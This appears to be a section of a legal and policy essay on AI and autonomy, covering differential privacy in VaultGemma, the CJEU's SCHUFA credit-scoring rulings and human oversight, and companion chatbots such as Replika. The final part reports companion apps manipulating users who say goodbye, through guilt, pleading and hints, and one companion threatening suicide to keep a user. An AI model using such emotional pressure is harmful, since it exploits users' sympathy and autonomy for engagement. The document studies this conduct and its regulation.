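VaultGemma's weakness in factual knowledge could matter most to users. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles from a title and used software to check each claim against the Wikipedia article. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 50.3% for a Gemma 2 model trained on the same data but with twice the parameters. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although those Wikipedia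 articles didn't exist when OpenAI trained it. In a related test, the software often disagreed with human checkers, but the software and the human checkers both found that private training made models less accurate.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on 30 invented facts. Without noise, a model already trained on English learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at 13 or below the model learned nothing. Noise impairs learning unusually badly when the dataset is this small, and VaultGemma learned many facts at an ε of 2 because it had billions of sequences. The result is still a warning for a hospital that wants to train a model privately on a few thousand records. The model may give a wrong answer about a rare disease it failed to learn, so a control that serves privacy can undermine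 reliability.

No larger or more capable model fully trained this way appears to have been released by early December 2026. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes VaultGemma as the first model of its size trained privately from scratch, and Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example in September. Much recent work concerns private fine-tuning, in which a developer applies differential privacy only while training an ordinary model further on sensitive data. One of VaultGemma's developers gave a talk on this in 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*. Private fine-tuning takes less computation and keeps more of the model's ability, but it leaves the original training data unprotected. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

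### Is a private model anonymous in law?

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a developer that can show its model is anonymous avoids most of the law's requirements when running it. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which Ireland requested during Meta's pause, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case.

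The opinion sets two conditions for a model to count as anonymous. The likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, even by accident. Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, against all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Authorities may expect stronger evidence for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a company's employees can access. A model that imitates a particular person's voice cannot be anonymous, because its purpose is to reproduce that person's data.

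The EDPB names differential privacy as a technique that authorities should consider, but gives no value for ε and treats no single measure as conclusive. It also notes that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Differential privacy has an advantage here because it limits every attack, including ones not yet invented.

VaultGemma's guarantee would still not settle the matter, because Google's ε applies to each sequence, while the opinion calls for protection of every person. The EDPB also sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". A rise from 1% to 7% in the chance that a public web page was in the training data would harm hardly anyone, but the same rise for a list of HIV patients could be serious. It is therefore sensible to judge case by case, but this means developers can't calculate in advance whether they have done enough.

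The EDPB moved towards a method in July 2026 with its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, the same data may be anonymous for one organisation but not for another that has more information. To find out whether an inference depends on someone's data, an assessor can compare versions of a dataset or model made with and without that person's records. Brännvall and colleagues point out that differential privacy limits the difference in the same comparison. But they criticise the draft for requiring tests without explaining how to design them or how far to trust the results. They want developers to validate privacy tests as manufacturers validate medical ones, by trying them on cases with a known answer and stating the smallest leak the tests can detect. The consultation closed on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*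 (2026), so the final version may still address this criticism.

Anonymity could be especially valuable to a developer that trained its model unlawfully. According to Opinion 28/2024, if the finished model is anonymous, the earlier breach should not make its later use unlawful. Authorities could still punish the training itself, for example with a fine or, where proportionate, an order to erase the dataset or the model.

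### Who decides how small ε should be

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets a value for ε. The most detailed official guidance is NIST's Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), a piece of soft law that helps organisations judge claims about differential privacy. The 2023 draft described an ε of 1 or less as giving strong protection in most cases. It noted that many real systems used values up to 20, and that those at the higher end did not always protect people in practice. Gary Howarth, a co-author of the guide, said in NIST's announcement of the final version that there was "no simple answer" to balancing privacy with usefulness.

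Specialists disagree widely about acceptable values of ε. Those interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) mentioned figures from 0.001 to 20. Several preferred 4 or less, and one considered anything above 10 basically no privacy. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) argues that large values have no clear meaning and companies could misuse the label "differential privacy" to suggest protection they don't provide. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) counters that leakage is hard to estimate by any method, and that what counts as one record deserves more scrutiny than the exact ε.

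VaultGemma supports the second view. If Google had halved ε to 1, the limit for the woman in five sequences would still have been 60%. If Google had been able to apply the guarantee to each person rather than each sequence, with ε still at 2, her limit would have been 7%, however often she appeared.

A developer can therefore choose both its ε and its unit of protection, much as Microsoft's teams choose their own thresholds, but Google published its choices. If Google had misreported them, the FTC would have a specific claim to test, as it did with Everalbum's promises. Outsiders would find the claim harder to check. Anyone can download VaultGemma and attack it, and a sufficiently successful attack would disprove the guarantee, but failed attacks cannot prove that Google clipped the gradients and added the noise correctly. An auditor would need the code and records of the training run to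 verify that. NIST's draft proposed working towards standards and certification, which could give non-experts a reason to trust such claims. A later NIST draft by Gruen, Honaker and colleagues proposes a public database of systems that use differential privacy, which would at least make their settings easier to compare.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Google also released Gemma 2, which it trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but without differential privacy. VaultGemma's guarantee therefore doesn't protect someone whose words Gemma 2 has memorised. It also doesn't cover the stored training data, which a hacker could steal, or anything users later type into an application built on VaultGemma.

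Differential privacy also doesn't prevent conclusions about people that don't depend on their own data. NIST's draft gives the example of statistics showing that most people named Joe like pumpkin spice lattes. Leaving one Joe out of the data would hardly change that finding, but anyone could still use it to guess what he drinks. An insurer could similarly use a link between an occupation and a disease to guess a person's risk.

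The formula also takes the dataset D as given, so even an ε of 0.1 would not show that Google had a legal basis for collecting the text. The EDPB addresses that question in its 2026 guidelines on web scraping, according to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

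## The SCHUFA credit score: human review of automated decisions

Credit scoring infers things about a person from data about similar people, and differential privacy does not prevent this. A credit agency places each person in a group with comparable characteristics and predicts that they will repay a loan about as reliably as the group did. Even if the prediction is right for the group, it will be wrong for some of its members. Human autonomy means, among other things, that a machine should not judge a person's credit alone. The person should be able to reach somebody who will listen and can change the result.

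EU law protects autonomy in this sense mainly through two provisions. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without human involvement, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Both are based on the assumption that a person can improve on the machine's decision, but experiments suggest that people often don't.

### What Article 22 prohibits

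Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The recital that explains the article gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

There are three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In every case the person must at least be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

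Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve" on each of the computer's refusals. Under guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, this is not enough. The employee should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines are not legally binding, but courts have reasoned in the same way. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic role in deactivating drivers' accounts for suspected fraud.

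### A loan refused in Germany

The SCHUFA case concerned a harder version of the problem, in which one company calculates a score that another uses to decide whether to lend. SCHUFA is a private German credit agency that sells banks and other businesses scores estimating how likely a person is to meet their payment commitments. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She is called OQ in the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some that she said were wrong.

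SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms. It refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

In October 2018 OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU in October 2021 whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

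### Why the score is the decision

The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that SCHUFA's credit scoring is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to grant credit. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but a recital says the term may include a "measure" that affects someone. The CJEU considered this broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the applicant's score is too low. The CJEU concluded that if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, the score itself significantly affects the applicant, and the agency that calculates it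 is making an automated decision.

A narrower reading, under which only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, would have let SCHUFA avoid Article 22 by treating the score as preparatory work. OQ would then have had no right to learn from SCHUFA how it had reached the score. The bank would have had a duty to tell her, but banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, even though it is worded as a right. A company can therefore breach it even if no one objects, which matters because few borrowers know the right exists.

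The ruling still allows credit scores if one of the three exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court thought the only possible legal basis in German law was Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which requires a scientifically recognised statistical method and forbids scores based only on a person's address. But Paragraph 31 regulates the use of a score rather than its calculation, so the court seriously doubted that it was enough. The CJEU left that question to the German court, and warned that without a valid legal basis SCHUFA would be breaching the prohibition.

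### How strongly is "strongly"?

The CJEU gave no test for when a lender draws strongly on a score. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders do. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that the effect of a score depends mainly on how much lenders rely on it.

An agency's legal duties therefore depend on how its clients use the score. Suppose one bank rejects everyone who scores below 90, while another also looks at income, savings and ten years of account history, and lends to a third of the people below 90. The same score could be an automated decision when sent to the first bank but only information when sent to the second. The agency may not know how either bank uses it. A lender that wants to protect the agency could add a few other factors and say that the score no longer determines the result. An authority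 could test this claim by comparing scores with outcomes, but it would need to obtain both sets of records.

The same reasoning can apply outside lending. A landlord might reject tenants based on a purchased score, or an employer might interview only the 50 applicants a program ranks highest. Whoever produces the score or ranking could be making the decision, provided it determines the outcome and the other conditions are met. This makes it harder for each company to say the other is responsible when a person asks.

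### The right to an explanation

The Wiesbaden case established that a scoring agency can owe people an explanation, and a second case, from Austria, dealt with what that explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

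On 27 February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The agency must describe the "procedure and principles" it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her personal data it used and how (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025). It need not hand over the algorithm (CDBF, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*). The court held that a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation, because most people could not use it. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

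For example, an agency might tell a customer that she scored 58 when the operator required 60, and that she would have scored 62 if its records had not shown two changes of address in a year. She can then check whether she moved twice. With a list of 200 variables and their weights instead, she would know far more about the model but might still miss an error in her address records.

An agency can no longer refuse outright to give an explanation on the grounds of trade secrecy. If it believes the explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the customer's. This is better than what OQ encountered, where the agency judged its own claim to secrecy. The process can still take years, even when the dispute is over a €10 phone contract.

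Both judgments apply only where a machine in effect decides. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further for loans. If a lender's credit check involves any automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask a person at the lender for a clear explanation, give their own point of view and request a review, even if an employee took part in the check. But the directive covers only consumer credit, so the Austrian customer would still have to rely on the GDPR.

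### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. The dispute is mainly about the exception for contracts. A company can currently use it only if the automated decision is "necessary", which the authorities interpreted strictly in their 2018 guidelines. A bank that could reasonably have an employee assess each application would struggle to show that it needs to fully automate the decision. Under the proposal, a bank could automate the decision even if a person could have made it, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*.

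EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission was moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states' governments seemed to agree at first, and their first draft dropped the change, as EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported with approval. By April 2026 a version of the change had returned, less prominently. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the new compromise kept the prohibition in the article and put the looser interpretation of "necessary" in a recital.

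The May wording in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive. The company would have to compare only automated methods, not consider whether an employee could do the job less intrusively.

A recital creates no duties by itself, so a judge could still read "necessary" strictly, but a recital written specifically to reject that reading would be hard to ignore. Article 22 remains unchanged for now because the Council and Parliament have yet to negotiate a final text.

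If the looser reading prevails, lenders could automate more initial decisions, and applicants would rely on their right to have a person intervene afterwards. Whether applicants would lose much depends on how useful human involvement is in the initial decision compared with afterwards.

### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act regulates how the system is designed and applies even when a person makes the final decision. It covers high-risk systems, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, though a simple statistical formula may not count as AI under the Act. It starts to apply to these uses on 2 December 2027.

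While the system is in use, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely, for example with a stop button.

How far each measure goes depends on the risk and the context. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but there is no such rule for credit scoring.

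When a bank buys a credit score from an agency, the agency would usually be the provider, and the bank, as deployer, would have to assign the overseers. The agency would have to give the bank enough information to interpret the score, which could help fill the gap in knowledge that the CJEU identified in the SCHUFA case.

All this makes oversight possible, but Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. A bank employee could have full training, an easy-to-read screen and a working override button, and still agree with nearly everything the computer recommends.

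### When a reviewer makes decisions worse

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 100 of them wrong. An employee reviews every decision. She corrects 30% of the errors but also overturns 5% of the correct decisions, perhaps because a sound application looks odd to her.

She corrects 30 of the 100 errors, which leaves 70, but she also overturns 45 of the 900 correct decisions. The bank ends up with 115 wrong decisions, an error rate of 11.5%, compared with 10% without her review.

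This happens even though she is six times as likely to change a wrong decision as a correct one. There are nine correct decisions for every wrong one, so she has many more opportunities to do damage than to help. To break even with a 10% error rate, she would have to correct 45% of the errors or overturn no more than about 3.3% of the correct decisions. The same reviewer would be useful with a worse system:

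| Error rate of the AI alone | Errors she corrects, per 1,000 decisions | New errors she makes | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 49 | 6.3% |
| 10% | 30 | 45 | 11.5% |
| 20% | 60 | 40 | 18% |
| 30% | 90 | 35 | 24.5% |

This reviewer reduces errors only if the system is wrong in more than one case in seven. As AI improves, reviewers must improve too, or they will introduce more errors than they correct.

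The example uses invented figures and gives all errors equal weight. A bank might accept a few more bad loans to avoid refusing people who could repay. If the reviewer mostly corrected wrongful refusals and mostly introduced wrongful approvals, applicants could be better off despite the higher total number of errors. Even so, to show that human review improves its decisions, an institution would have to measure how often the reviewer is right to intervene, not just say that a human checks every decision.

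### What experiments have found

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people cannot provide the oversight such policies require. Of the 41 policies he examined, some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them relied on people to recognise when an algorithm was wrong. According to the research Green reviewed, people often follow bad advice, reject good advice and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Explanations of the algorithm's output don't consistently help.

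Green concluded from this that oversight policies can even do harm. A government agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

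Some of the evidence came from Green's own work. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), he and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to make predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants with the help of an algorithm. The participants could not accurately judge the quality of the algorithm's predictions or their own, and they did not rely on the algorithm more when it was more accurate. Their responses to its advice also showed racial bias.

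Online volunteers may not make decisions the way loan officers do. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, instead tested 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair.

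The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias, but their own prejudices still influenced the results. In interviews afterwards, the professionals said they put their company's interests before fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

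This is stronger evidence than Green had about the people Article 14 relies on. But it comes from an experiment in which nobody lost a real job or loan, and which mainly tested whether professionals would counteract discrimination. An employee who misses a pattern of bias across many applicants might still notice that one applicant's income is missing a zero.

Wider research supports a more qualified conclusion than Green's. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone did better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI alone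 did better. The table above shows roughly the same pattern, which suggests that the case for checking every decision weakens as systems improve.

### What review is still good for

Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes other than accuracy. Article 22 gives people the right to express their point of view and contest a decision. A refused applicant may know that a debt on her record belongs to someone with the same name, which checking the score would not reveal. Review also requires someone at the bank to hear her, give reasons and answer for the result, which matters even if the refusal stands.

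This is a good reason for review on request, but a weaker one for having an employee approve every decision. An employee who only confirms the computer's output hears nothing from the applicant and adds no information. If she has 30 seconds per case and a manager who questions every override, her approval also lets the bank give a misleading answer about who is accountable. Green's criticism fully applies to that arrangement.

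Reviewing only contested cases also improves the results. Suppose the same system makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, and 200 applicants contest the result, 60 of them rightly. The reviewer from the earlier example corrects 30% of those 60 errors, or 18, and wrongly overturns 5% of the other 140 decisions, or 7. The total falls from 100 errors to 89. She is no more skilful than before, but she does better because errors are more common among the cases she sees. In practice, the applicants' evidence should also help her recognise them. However, people must know they can object and have the time to do it, and this kind of review misses loans that the bank should have refused, because nobody contests them.

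A bank that still wants someone to check cases before the decision can design the task better. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by asking for their own answer first or making them wait for the recommendation. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants liked these designs least, and a bank's staff may well press for a quicker one.

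Reviewers also need information that the system lacks, enough time, and managers who don't treat each override as a delay. To test the review, the bank can slip in past applications whose correct outcome it knows, including some that the AI got wrong, and count how often each reviewer corrects an error or overturns a sound decision. If the system erred in one case in ten, and reviewers corrected 30% of its errors but overturned 5% of its sound decisions, they would fix 3 errors per 100 applications and introduce 4.5. The bank could then stop reviewing every decision and assign its staff to the applicants who object.

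## Replika and companion chatbots: protection from manipulation

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions that a machine makes for them. Human autonomy also requires that nobody steer the decisions people make themselves by hidden or exploitative means. Companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend, partner or mentor, put this kind of autonomy at risk because their makers usually earn more the longer users stay. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports that the number of active companion apps rose from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025.

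Testing whether a chatbot has undermined someone's autonomy is harder than auditing a refused loan. The refusal leaves a record of the score, date and outcome, and an auditor can rerun the application with different data. To show that a chatbot steered someone into talking for another hour, an investigator has to establish what the person would have done otherwise, which even that person may not know. Researchers can only estimate this by comparing groups of people who received different messages.

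### Persuasion, manipulation and dependence

Suppose a user says goodnight to a companion app. If the app reminds her that she wanted to practise Spanish every day and hasn't yet today, it is persuading her. It states its reason openly, the reason relates to her own goals, and she can reject it. If the app says it will be frightened without her, it is manipulating her, because it exploits her sympathy for a feeling the company has no grounds to claim the software has. If after three months she can't sleep without talking to the app, she has become dependent on it.

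People can become dependent on a chatbot without being manipulated. Participants in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) came to rely on chatbots that had repeatedly comforted or advised them. Manipulation can work on someone who has used an app for only five minutes.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from them. A chatbot's plea for the user to stay fits this definition only partly, because the user can read the plea and most adults know that apps exist to make money. The plea is manipulative mainly because it exploits the user's reluctance to hurt anyone, which a definition based on secrecy does not cover.

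Manipulation is also hard to measure separately from honest persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) recorded how people's beliefs and behaviour changed when they discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. It called the result "persuasive efficacy" because participants may have responded to honest arguments as well as manipulative ones.

### Italy's case against Replika

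Replika launched in 2017 and belongs to Luka, a San Francisco company. On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before it acted against ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop using the personal data of people in Italy. The authority cited risks to minors and emotionally fragile people, according to Reuters' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* (2023). Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns* reported that some users had complained of unwanted sexual comments and that the authority feared children were receiving similar replies. Luka said minors could not use the service, but it had no way to check users' ages.

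The Garante fined Luka €5 million on 10 April 2025 and announced the decision that May. It found that at the time of the block Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check users' ages. It also found that the age checks Luka had since introduced were deficient. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika.

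According to the EDPB's summary, the breaches concerned the legal basis, transparency, responsibility for compliance and privacy by design, not manipulation. An authority could try to argue that using a person's confidences to put emotional pressure on them violates the GDPR's requirement to use personal data fairly, but the summary contains no such argument. Luka could therefore correct every fault the Garante found without changing how Replika responds to an adult who wants to log off.

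The Garante's choice was reasonable because it enforces data protection law, the AI Act did not yet exist in February 2023, and an investigator can prove that an app has no age check by opening an account. Luka has challenged the decision in court, and the case is pending, according to the Garante's announcement. The Garante lost its ChatGPT fine because of the rule on lead authorities, but that rule may not help Luka, since the EDPB lists the Replika case as a national one.

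### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

The best-known evidence of manipulation comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). In its first analysis, of conversations with three chatbots, users said goodbye in about 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in long ones. An app can therefore often detect when someone is about to leave.

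The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the user's side of 200 short conversations with each app. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers independently judged whether the app's reply to each goodbye was emotionally manipulative, and they almost always agreed.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
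|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. Such tactics followed an average of 37.4% of goodbyes across the first five apps, or 31% when Flourish, a wellbeing app, is included. The paper's abstract gives the higher figure and calls the 1,200 goodbyes "real", although a model wrote the conversations that led up to them. The audit can't show how an app treats someone who has used it for two years. It does show that several apps use these tactics on new users, and Flourish's result shows that a companion app can operate without them.

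De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. After a neutral farewell, they stayed 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When Jessie said it needed them and begged them not to leave, they stayed 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages.

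The largest effect, which the researchers describe as a 14-fold increase, amounted to about three messages and 82 seconds from paid participants. The reasons they stayed are more worrying than the time, because curiosity and anger explained the effect and enjoyment did not. Among those who kept writing and whose conversations the researchers coded, 75% repeated that they wanted to go and 43% were polite about it, with some reassuring Jessie.

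In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and said how they would react. Begging and physical restraint made them much more likely to say they would abandon the app. The hint about one more thing did not, although they recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Companies may therefore drop the crudest tactics to avoid losing customers, but they have little commercial reason to drop the hint, which works best.

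### Evidence from longer use

These experiments lasted minutes, but the more serious worry is manipulation over months. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion kept asking her to prove that she loved it and never accepted her answer. Another woman's companion criticised her clothes, and threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship. Some participants had these relationships with general-purpose chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude.

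This study gives stronger evidence than the audit does of what pressure can look like in a real relationship. It cannot show how common such pressure is, because the researchers recruited some of the participants from people who had posted about their companions online.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and those who continued had slightly lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. This indirect effect of early use on wellbeing was tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Because the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time, lonely people may have turned to the chatbot, rather than the chatbot making them lonely.

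Randomised experiments avoid that problem, but their results so far are mixed. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly an AI model sought a relationship with the participant. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later, but repeated contact was associated with more distress at parting, and distressed participants were more likely to want AI companionship in future. By contrast, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks afterwards, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

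### Would the AI Act ban a plea to stay?

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is the EU's most direct protection against manipulation. A system breaks it only if it meets several conditions together, so an app that answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" doesn't necessarily break it. The European Commission explained the conditions in its February 2025 guidelines on banned practices, which don't bind the courts.

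The prohibition applies only if the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The plea isn't subliminal, since the user reads it, but it is arguably both purposefully manipulative and deceptive. The company may argue that nobody instructed the software to plead. De Freitas and colleagues couldn't determine whether the replies came from deliberate instructions or emerged from training, and the companion that threatened suicide was a character another user had created. Under the guidelines, a system that learned manipulative tactics from its training can still meet this condition. The user's awareness of the tactic isn't a complete defence either, because a recital covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

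The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. The experiments are good evidence of an effect, since the groups differed only in the reply they received. It is less clear that the effect is material. The chatbot's begging added an average of 26 seconds, which would be hard to call a material distortion, but the same plea every night for a year might be one.

That distortion has to come from appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. Most of the participants who kept writing to Jessie knew they wanted to leave and said so, which suggests that they stayed out of politeness and that their judgement was intact. The case for impairment is stronger when a user believes that her companion suffers in her absence, because she is then basing her decision on a false belief.

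Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The guidelines include psychological harm, and one of their examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. The guidelines don't treat every effect as significant, so a chatbot that used subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking would not be banned, even if stopping was unpleasant.

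The harm condition is the hardest to prove. De Freitas and colleagues showed that pleas at the end of a conversation keep people talking, and Zhang and colleagues found a weak link between long-term use and lower wellbeing, but no experiment has shown that such pleas cause harm over months. A single plea to an ordinary adult is therefore probably legal, while repeated threats of suicide to a dependent user probably are not. De Freitas and colleagues write that the farewell tactics match the Act's definition of manipulation, but they overlook how much the harm condition excludes.

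A neighbouring ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It does not require that the person's ability to make a decision be impaired, so it would be easier to use on behalf of a child. It still requires significant harm, and it does not list loneliness as a vulnerability.

### California's SB 243

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and sets duties that are easier to check. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also have and publish a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made.

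If the operator knows a user is a minor, the app must also tell them they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal costs, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

An outsider can test most of this by opening an account and reading the screen, and a victim can sue without waiting for a regulator. But SB 243 doesn't ban the plea. An early draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots encouraging more use, for example through rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that requirement. A 15-year-old who chats for two hours and 50 minutes may never see a reminder. An operator that doesn't find out users' ages may also owe them less, which is the reverse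 of what the Garante demanded.

There is only weak evidence for the disclosure rule's premise that people are harder to manipulate when they know they are talking to software. De Freitas's participants knew that Jessie was an AI and still tried not to offend it. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but that he felt she existed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings against manipulation in chats. It measured whether people noticed a tactic separately from whether they went along with it, because noticing a tactic does not guarantee resistance.

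### The Character.AI lawsuits

The lawsuits against Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, began before SB 243 existed and relied on older law. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in Florida in October 2024, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims and that the app was not a product.

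On 20 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. As Moen (2026) reports in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, she held that the app was a product for claims arising from its defects, such as missing age checks, rather than from the ideas it expressed. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

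She never had to decide the question because the parties reached a settlement in principle in January 2026. Garcia's case ended on 15 October as part of a global settlement with many families. The terms are not on the court's docket. According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by late October.

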